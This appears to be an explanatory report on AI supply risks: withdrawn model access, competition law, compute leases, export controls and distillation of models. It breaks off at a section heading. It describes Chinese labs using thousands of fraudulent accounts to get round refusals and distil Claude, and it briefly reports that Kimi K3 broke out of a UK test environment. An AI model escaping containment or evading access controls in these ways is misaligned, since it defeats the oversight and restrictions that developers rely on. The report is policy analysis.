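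Later that summer Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude, citing OpenAI's conduct and apparently without notice. The newsletter AI Central reports that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking (comparing models on the same tasks) before a major launch, and that Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing systems. OpenAI replied that comparing models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, so the two disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI's staff had done more than that.

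AI Central writes that Anthropic was enforcing the same prohibition against both OpenAI and Windsurf. That fits OpenAI's case better than Windsurf's, because Anthropic's stated worry about Windsurf was who might soon own it. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX, which has a competing model, acquired it. IDC suggests that Anthropic valued its wider relationship with SpaceX, which rents compute to Anthropic. If so, the maker of a coding tool can't predict from a supplier's past decisions whether it will lose access after a takeover, because that depends on what else the supplier wants from the buyer.

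### The American right to refuse

Cursor had no defence under its contract because OpenAI was exercising a right in that contract. Nayara, the Indian refiner, could at least argue that Microsoft had broken a valid agreement. Any attempt to compel OpenAI to keep supplying Cursor would have had to rely on competition law.

The US Supreme Court held in *Colgate* (1919) that a private business may choose its customers, as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation, therefore seldom requires a company to help a competitor.

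The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket to all four, until the larger company ended the arrangement. When the smaller company tried to put together its own package, the larger one refused to sell it lift tickets, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company. It had given up a profitable arrangement and turned away paying customers without a convincing business reason, which suggested that it was accepting a loss to hurt its competitor.

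In *Trinko* (2004), the Court read this exception narrowly. Verizon, which owned New York's local telephone network, had allegedly filled its competitors' orders late or badly. The Court found no violation of the Sherman Act and described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It reasoned that a company forced to share what it builds has less incentive to build it, that judges are ill-suited to set prices and terms, and that making competitors negotiate can help them collude. Lower courts have since generally required both an earlier voluntary and profitable arrangement and a refusal that makes no business sense except as a way to exclude a competitor.

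Cursor could show the earlier arrangement. It could also argue that OpenAI was giving up revenue to help Codex. The rest of the claim would be weak:

- Courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than about half of its market, and IDC saw no decisive leader in AI coding.
- OpenAI had a business reason that a judge could believe, because Musk had admitted under oath what xAI did.
- Cursor's users could still buy OpenAI's models at the ordinary price, whereas the owner of the fourth mountain couldn't buy tickets at any price.

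OpenAI's 5 per cent share of model use in Cursor, a leading coding tool, matters most in judging whether it has monopoly power. A company with a monopoly of coding models would be unlikely to supply so little of what such a tool uses. But the figure isn't OpenAI's share of the whole market, and Cursor's users may be unusual.

A case against Facebook is a closer precedent than the ski resort case. The Federal Trade Commission complained that Facebook had refused competing apps access to its API, the interface that outside software uses to connect to it. In 2021 Judge James Boasberg ruled that a general policy of refusing competitors was lawful. He thought that withdrawing access from a particular competitor might be unlawful, but the examples dated from 2013 and were too old to support the order the commission wanted.

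### The European tests

European Union law is stricter with powerful companies. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company to abuse a dominant position, and refusing to supply can be an abuse.

The usual test comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper with 3.6 per cent of daily circulation and wanted to use the only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers, which belonged to a much larger competitor. The Court of Justice said that refusing such access is abusive only if the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that asks, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner could sell his paper by post and in shops and kiosks, which counted as substitutes even though they were worse for him. The competitor's service also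 wasn't indispensable just because he was too small to afford his own. He would have had to show that even a publisher as large as his competitor couldn't run a second service profitably.

Cursor would fail this test because, by Truell's own figure, it gets about 95 per cent of its traffic from other models and can't easily claim that it would disappear without OpenAI's. Personal keys and other clouds, like the kiosks in Bronner, are less convenient but they work.

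The Court narrowed the test in February 2025 in the *Android Auto* case. Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. Enel X, an Italian company with an app for finding and booking charging points, asked Google in 2018 to make the app work with Android Auto. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority later fined it €102 million. The Court held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use as well as itself. It is enough that the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal could harm competition. The competitor's survival doesn't rule out that harm. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. If it has to build the connection, it can charge a fair price.

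The *Android Auto* ruling would help Cursor, because OpenAI offers its API to outside developers. OpenAI could answer that Enel X wanted to put its app on Google's platform, whereas Cursor wants to buy an input for its own product. No court has decided whether that difference matters. The larger obstacle is that Cursor would still have to prove that OpenAI was dominant and that competition was likely to be harmed, because *Android Auto* dropped only the requirement of indispensability. EU authorities seldom find dominance below a market share of 40 per cent. Losing a supplier that handled 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, when other suppliers were offering more, is poor evidence of harm to competition.

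An older case, *Commercial Solvents* (1974), is closer to OpenAI's position as both supplier and competitor. A chemical company decided to make a tuberculosis drug itself and stopped selling the raw material to an existing customer that made the same drug. The Court ruled that this was an abuse of dominance. But that company controlled nearly the whole world supply of the material, and OpenAI has no comparable control over the supply of coding models.

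The Next Web also considers the EU's rules for cloud customers. Since September 2025, customers have been able to leave a provider on two months' notice and take their data within 30 days. Nobody has ruled on whether these rules cover a model's API. Even if they do, they only protect customers who want to leave, so they would not help one whose supplier ends the service.

### If one model had no substitute

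If Astra could do work that most programmers needed and no other model could do, Cursor's traffic would shift heavily towards OpenAI. A court might well then find OpenAI dominant, and a European judge could call the model indispensable even under *Bronner*.

A claim under American law would still be difficult. OpenAI had sold Cursor its earlier models but had never supplied Astra, so it could deny that it was ending any arrangement over that model. A new company that OpenAI had never served would have almost no case. European law is more favorable to newcomers, since *Bronner* and *Android Auto* both concerned companies seeking access for the first time.

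If Cursor's claim grew stronger, so would OpenAI's excuse, because a model far ahead of the others is likely to be more dangerous in the wrong hands and more worth copying. According to Engadget, OpenAI had already slowed Astra's development because of cybersecurity concerns. A court would have to ask whether a milder measure than refusal would deal with the risk. The December agreement would count against OpenAI on that point, since OpenAI supplied Astra to SpaceX once the contract contained protections OpenAI accepted.

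Reuters and Constantin mention no competition complaint in their accounts of that agreement. The nearest inquiry concerns AI developers seeking access to a messaging service. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta, which had changed its terms to keep other companies' AI chatbots off WhatsApp.

The same month, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, about a month after it began considering such an order. Enel X had waited more than six years for the judgment on Android Auto, long enough for several generations of AI models to be replaced. An interim order issued as quickly as Italy's could have helped Cursor within its 76 days, but Windsurf would have lost Claude weeks before it arrived.

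## Rented compute during a shortage

When OpenAI gave Cursor notice in August 2026, Anthropic promised the coding tool more compute. Anthropic was renting compute from SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, on terms that let either side end the deal with 90 days' notice. Few suppliers had chips to spare in 2026, so a customer given three months' warning could not easily have rented elsewhere.

### Why compute was scarce

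Demand grew much faster than the companies had planned for. Anthropic had prepared for roughly tenfold growth in 2026, but in May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was on course for 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion. Anthropic had too few chips to serve all its users, who complained about outages and usage limits. In November customers were still waiting for Nvidia's chips.

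A shortage of memory limited the supply of AI chips. An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory, and new factories take years to build. It takes up about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and computers. SK Hynix had sold its entire 2026 output by October 2025, and Micron had sold all of its 2026 high-bandwidth memory by December.

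Finished chips also need electricity, and many data-centre developers no longer rely on the grid for it. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants that developers plan to build for themselves, enough to power 65 per cent of American homes. Many of these plants may never be built, but the plans show how hard developers find it to get power from a utility. In June the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Elon Musk has said that power, cooling and electrical equipment are the constraints on how quickly SpaceX can expand, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

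### How suppliers ration

Suppliers can ration by raising prices, but they also choose among buyers who would all pay. Chipmakers tend to favour large customers that order early. In December 2025, for example, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could serve bigger customers.

A buyer of compute can secure a place in the queue by promising to pay for years. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless one side seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, and Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). These contracts protect Anthropic from a sudden cut-off, but they would be very expensive if its growth stopped. Anthropic's commitments totalled about $900.9 billion by November,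 nearly all for computing and infrastructure, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports.

AI developers then ration their compute among customers. They limit how many requests each customer can send in a given period and retire old models to free chips. The night before Anthropic announced its lease from SpaceX, xAI, by then part of SpaceX, told users of several Grok models that those models would shut down in about two weeks. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, wondered whether the models had been running on the chips Anthropic was about to rent, but nobody seems to have confirmed this.

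The US government may have tried to influence this rationing as a customer. In April 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, which about 50 already had. Officials mainly worried about security, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Some also feared that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

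The claim about compute has only one source, an unnamed person. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House was opposed, but *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) attributes the worry about compute to the Journal. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Less than a week later, Anthropic announced that it was renting a whole data centre from a competitor. The company was plainly short of compute in general, though it may have had enough for a model with only about 120 users.

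### The lease of Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train Grok. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of the centre's capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

SpaceX had these chips to spare while the rest of the industry was short of them. It had already moved Grok's training to Colossus 2, a newer and larger site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that communication delays and mismatched chips had made it hard to link Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centres. xAI reportedly used less than half of Colossus 1's capacity during 2025 (IBTimes UK, *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*).

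SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in the prospectus for its public share sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, and that either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The agreements by then covered about 325,000 chips, some of them in Colossus 2, so the rent is roughly $3,800 per chip per month.

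A week later Musk described a much shorter commitment. He wrote that SpaceX had agreed to a 180-day lease, and that after the 180 days either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but added that if compute became very tight, "we might need it back at some point."

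Musk's description and the prospectus conflict less than they appear to. The contract runs until 2029 but lets either side leave early, so Anthropic would pay the full $45 billion only if neither did. In early June SpaceX amended the prospectus to say that neither side could give notice during the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant. Taken literally, his description would have guaranteed Anthropic about 270 days.

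SpaceX had a legal reason to emphasise how easily the lease could end. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, had asked whether SpaceX should publish the contracts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company's answer that it didn't have to, because its business did not substantially depend on them. Either party could leave without penalty, and SpaceX said the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". In other words, SpaceX thought cutting Anthropic off would cost it very little while the shortage lasted.

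The first 180 days would have ended at the beginning of November. Neither side left, and by then the two companies had agreed to a larger deal. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, disclosed several agreements with SpaceX, signed and amended between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | Monthly payment | When either side may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
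| 20 May | SpaceX | $1.25 billion | On 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Musk | Not stated | After 180 days, on 90 days' notice |
| Early June | SpaceX | $1.25 billion | After three months, on 90 days' notice |
| 26 October | Anthropic | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | After January or March 2027, depending on the agreement, on 90 days' notice |

The October terms gave Anthropic a few more months of security. Neither company can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March under the other, so the earliest either could leave is between April and June.

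Outsiders soon began to speculate about which company would end the contract first. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could use the exit clause to demand a much higher rent. Musk replied that the clause worked in both directions, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap, according to 金融界's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). An unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts then circulated online, claiming that Anthropic would not extend the contract beyond mid-2027. Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but expected the opposite, as 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice by mid-November. On 18 November Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, but Anthropic has announced no such order.

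### Musk's condition about harming humanity

When the lease became public in May, Musk also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

No published contract text supports this. Roytburg (2026) noted at the time, in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, that the condition was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract either. The termination terms that Cape Fear Advisors quote from both companies mention only the initial periods and the 90 days' notice. SpaceX has kept the contracts themselves out of its filings, so an unpublished clause could still exist.

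Musk hardly needs a special clause, because SpaceX can end the agreements for any reason once the initial periods are over, including a belief about humanity that nobody else shares. Such a clause would matter only if it let SpaceX take the chips back during an initial period or without waiting 90 days. In November, Musk said he would end the contracts if he felt Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*.

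Willison called the condition a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Musk has changed his mind about the company quickly before. In February he called its AI "misanthropic and evil", and in May, after spending time with its senior staff, he said he was impressed. Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Roytburg, gave the deal an 80 per cent chance of lasting two years and thought the risk of it ending sooner came from Musk.

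Musk's remark that SpaceX "might need it back" is a more ordinary threat, and probably a more serious one. In a shortage, a company that rents out compute may want the chips for itself, even if it has nothing against the customer, wants no concession from it and sees no danger in what it does.

### What Anthropic would lose, and how soon

Anthropic would keep its models if SpaceX ended the lease, because it could copy the weights and its data to another data centre during the notice period. It would lose the use of the chips when that period ended, which would reduce its capacity to train models and answer requests.

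Customers would probably notice lower usage limits first. Anthropic raised the limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, and for developers using its Opus models as soon as it had Colossus 1, and it might have to lower them again. It could protect customers for a while by postponing training, but that would delay its next models. It would not shut down altogether, since it also rents compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

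Ninety days is a short time to replace this much compute. Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to take about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, but delivery starts only in 2027, according to *meet the father of claude*, a page by the investment firm InterCapital. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports that Google had itself agreed by June to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX, with delivery due by 30 September. Anthropic expected to wait until December for the last of the capacity it had ordered from SpaceX between May and October. It got Colossus 1 quickly only because the site was already built and SpaceX wasn't using it.

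The replacement might also use different chips. Software written for Nvidia's processors needs work before it runs well on Google's or Amazon's. Anthropic has an advantage because it already uses all three. Andrew Moore, who once led Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Such plans would help it decide which work to give up first, but they could not produce hundreds of thousands of chips in a quarter.

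SpaceX now has much more to lose than it did in June. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX may have been right that it could easily find other customers at $1.25 billion a month, but few companies could replace Anthropic at $3.1 billion a month, even in a shortage. According to IBTimes UK, The New York Times reported that Musk temporarily renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August. In that position, SpaceX would be reluctant to cut off its largest customer unless Grok improved enough to need the chips.

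The balance may also change as SpaceX builds more. It had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September, and Musk said in October that he would be surprised if it brought less than 13 online by the end of 2027. His companies often miss his targets, but if SpaceX and its competitors come near such figures, Anthropic will be able to leave more easily and SpaceX will have more trouble finding other customers for the capacity.

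Nobody is likely to stop SpaceX from ending a lease if it gives proper notice. A court could enforce the notice period or award damages if SpaceX left too early, but would have no obvious reason to extend a lease that SpaceX was entitled to end. Competition law would be little help either, because many other companies rent out chips. Any attempt to keep the lease going would therefore have to come from the government.

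### Governments at the head of the queue

The United States can already put its own orders first under the Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The European Union has a narrower power under its Chips Act, in force since September 2023.

The EU can use its power only after declaring a crisis. The European Commission must first find that a serious disruption has caused a chip shortage that is keeping critical sectors such as energy, transport or health care from getting or repairing essential products. It then proposes a "crisis stage", which the member states' governments can activate for up to 12 months. During that stage the Commission can demand information from chip companies, buy chips on behalf of several countries and, as its strongest measure, issue priority-rated orders.

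These work much like rated orders under the American law, and the factory must get a fair price. But the Commission can send them mainly to factories that have sought a special status under the act, or that took public money on the condition that they might receive such orders.

This would do little for a European AI company that could not get compute. No factory in the EU makes chips like Nvidia's, and most high-bandwidth memory comes from Asia. A Commission order could not make TSMC's factories in Taiwan serve Europe first, just as the Dutch minister could not make Nexperia's Dongguan plant ship its chips. The act covers chips and the materials for making them but not rented computing capacity, so it gives nobody a claim on space in a data centre. A shortage that only slowed AI developers down would probably not meet the test for a crisis.

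The member states have apparently never activated the crisis stage, even when carmakers ran short of Nexperia's chips in 2025. Chipmakers objected to priority-rated orders while the EU was negotiating the act. These orders don't produce more chips, so another customer has to wait, possibly a hospital supplier outside Europe. Companies may also turn down European subsidies or build elsewhere if taking the money lets officials decide which orders they fill first. The Commission responds that it would use the power only when critical sectors were already failing, and that taxpayers who help pay for a factory should get something back in an emergency.

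The second Chips Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026, still needs approval before it can change any of this. Even then, stronger crisis powers would apply only to companies under EU jurisdiction. For AI, Europe would gain more from having advanced chip factories and data centres on its own territory, but building them would take many years.

Some American lawmakers have tried to give domestic buyers priority in buying AI chips. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored mainly by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have applied to sales of advanced chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Before exporting, sellers would have had to certify that they had offered the chips to American customers first, that none of those customers was waiting for an order and that the foreign buyer was not getting better terms. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the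 annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill in December.

Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill, and both would have benefited as large American buyers of scarce chips. Nvidia opposed it and said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. Nvidia wanted to keep its foreign sales, but the bill did have a serious problem. Some American customer is nearly always waiting during a shortage, so a seller could rarely have made the required certification honestly. The bill would therefore have worked as an export ban. Supporters who wanted to deny China the chips would have welcomed that, but it goes well beyond giving Americans a fair place in the queue.

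A milder version of the idea took effect anyway through the Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, which put American orders first. The department has approved sales on those terms, but Beijing let in so few H200s that the department has hardly needed the rule to keep chips available for American buyers.

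## Published weights and copied models

SpaceX can take back the chips it rents to Anthropic once the notice period ends, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back, because everyone who has downloaded them has the whole model and can copy it. Even a developer that keeps its weights private can lose some of its advantage, because competitors can train their own models on the answers its model gives.

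### What a publisher gives up

Once weights are public, the developer cannot limit their use on someone else's server, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains. Its remaining control over users is the licence, which it can enforce only where a court can reach them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no account to close and little prospect of winning a case in China. A company in California or Germany has more reason to obey a licence, since the developer could sue it there.

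Many developers don't keep even that much control. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that grants an "irrevocable" right to copy and use the work. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its R1 model under the similarly permissive MIT licence.

A publisher can still withhold later versions, corrections and technical help. It can also withhold its training data, which open-weight developers don't necessarily release (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Without that data, users can adapt the model they have but could not easily build its successor. The publisher can also close its own hosted service, but this matters less because any cloud company with enough chips can run the same weights. A user cut off from all of these has a model that works as well as before but gradually falls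 behind newer ones.

### The American control on weights

The US government has tried once to control the export of weights themselves, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* calls this the first export control on weights in American law. The rule applied to closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A new foreign direct product rule, described in Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, extended it to some models produced abroad.

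Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the framework exempted published weights. American export law generally doesn't cover information that is already public, and requiring a licence to send a file abroad would achieve nothing if anyone there could already download it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time.

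The same reasoning led the bureau to exempt some closed models. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the control did not apply to a model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a larger model, so in principle a Chinese developer could have loosened the American control by publishing one.

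Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department announced two days earlier that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025), so nobody found out whether the government could have enforced it. An employee can send weights abroad over the network in a few hours, whereas chips have to be shipped.

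### Refusing hosted access to China

OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China, but many Chinese developers used them anyway. In June 2024 the company told them it would start blocking requests from unsupported countries and regions on 9 July. Three Chinese companies with their own models, Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu, quickly offered these developers free use and help with switching. Some Chinese companies could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

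Anthropic also refused to serve companies in China, but their foreign subsidiaries could still sign up. In September 2025 it closed this gap by excluding any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate, and that the companies could use Claude to improve competing models. The US government adopted a similar ownership test for its Entity List later that month.

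The new rule took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That was a few per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had just passed $5 billion.

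Replacing Claude was fairly easy, though the replacement was usually not as good. Within days, Zhipu offered Claude's customers free use and a cheaper plan for programmers. Several Chinese developers had already designed their services to accept requests in Claude's format, so programmers could keep their tools and change little more than the address and account key. ByteDance's coding tool Trae, which has an international version, lost access to Claude that November but kept running on other developers' models.

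Both refusals also helped the Chinese developers that Anthropic feared as competitors. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), an AFP report, says that the absence of OpenAI's products had spurred the growth of Chinese models. Chinese developers would have built models anyway, but they gained customers who might otherwise have paid an American company. Anthropic can reasonably answer that it meant to avoid strengthening the Chinese military, and that this was worth losing some customers.

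### Distillation as a way round refusal

A company that cannot buy access to a model openly can use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes commercial resellers that spread requests from Chinese laboratories across large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network included more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to a Just Security article, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

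Anthropic says that Chinese developers used this access to distil Claude. Developers also often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, classes both this practice and distillation from open models whose licences permit it as authorised in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, explains why the practice works so well (CNAS (2026)). A developer first trains its model to imitate good answers, then gives it hard problems with checkable solutions and rewards it for solving them. A model that starts out better solves more of the problems, so it learns more from the second stage. A developer that copies another model's answers gets this better start without working up to it through several generations of its own models.

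Anthropic has published the most detailed counts:

| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, multi-step tasks | June 2026 |

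Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the first three developers combined. In a letter to senators and White House officials, it alleged that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts, Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. The alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*.

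OpenAI has made similar accusations with fewer numbers. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, describes an operation that began in the first week of July. Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were behind part of the operation, but gave no hard evidence. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI said in November that it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

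Alibaba had no comment on the accusation. Other Chinese replies mostly defend the technique. A brief from Fudan University (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique that the United States has turned into a matter of national security. In the state-run Global Times, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In September Beijing threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026), *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

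The Chinese critics are right that distillation is common, and Musk has admitted under oath that his American company xAI did it too. But that doesn't rebut the charge that the laboratories used fraudulent accounts to get round a refusal. Anthropic says it traced some of the traffic to particular researchers and that other companies saw the same patterns. Outsiders cannot check these claims because the logs are private.

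Even if the accusations are true, a contract gives Anthropic little protection, because a Chinese developer has little to fear from an American claim for breach of contract. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the three leading American developers treated the practice as a breach of their terms of service. In June two senators planned an amendment that would blacklist or sanction Chinese companies caught doing it. That penalty would be stronger, but only for companies that still needed something from the United States.

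### What answers can and cannot transfer

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, though the counts alone don't establish this. Anthropic has long supported chip controls, and the claim helps it explain why Chinese models improved despite them.

If each of the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba contained 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, they would total 144 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024. A laboratory cannot build a leading model from that amount alone and still needs its own data, engineers and chips for most of the training.

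But a small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model substantially. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced mainly with R1, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. So millions of good answers about coding could be very useful to a laboratory that already has a strong model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude might have improved a few skills but can hardly explain its models' general strength.

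American developers try to make their models' output less useful for copying by hiding the step-by-step reasoning and showing users only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a test of how much this helps. Researchers trained copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the exact reasoning and the other from what an ordinary user sees.

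The version with the exact reasoning usually did better on cyber tests at first. After further training by trial and reward, it led only when both versions could use the most computing tested and fell behind when they had less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI takes the results as a reason to protect the reasoning. The results also suggest that hiding it is only a partial defence, because a competitor can make up some of the difference with its own training. Hiding the reasoning also leaves the answers exposed, since every paying customer has to receive them.

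A copier still depends on the original in one respect, because distillation can copy a new ability only after somebody has released a model that has it. The delay can be short. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer could prevent this by serving only a few vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it would lose most of its sales.

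Stealing the weights would remove these limits, since the thief would have the complete model and could run it without the developer's safeguards. A thief might be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee with a grievance. The developer might not notice for months, and it could not recall a stolen copy, just as it cannot recall a published one. It could try to keep the theft secret or sue anyone who openly sold the model, but neither would stop a government from using it privately. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on preventing theft, by limiting who can access the weights and how much data can leave the building. The Chinese government also worries about theft from its own companies and has considered making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

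### How open models limit the loss

Someone who loses every closed model can fall back on the best published one, so the damage depends on how far that model trails the closed ones. Researchers usually measure this by taking an open model's score and counting the months since a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research institute, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. That December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave a range of four to eight months. Both estimates predate Mythos and Astra, and the gap may have changed since. Developers can also train their models towards the tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary work.

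If the lag is six months, a company that loses access to American models falls back to about what those models could do six months earlier. That would inconvenience a software firm but rarely put it out of business. Having this fallback also limits what a supplier can demand, because a customer will not concede more than those six months of progress are worth to it.

Cybersecurity may be an exception, since a defender whose model is six months older than the attacker's could miss important flaws. But published models are no longer weak in this field either, which weakens the case for withholding a closed model as a precaution. Hackers have used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike researchers cited by Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment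 at the UK AI Security Institute.

Falling back on open weights also requires chips. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes eight of them, and serving many users at a useful speed takes more. Open weights therefore protect users much better against losing a model than against losing compute.

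### China's controls on future releases

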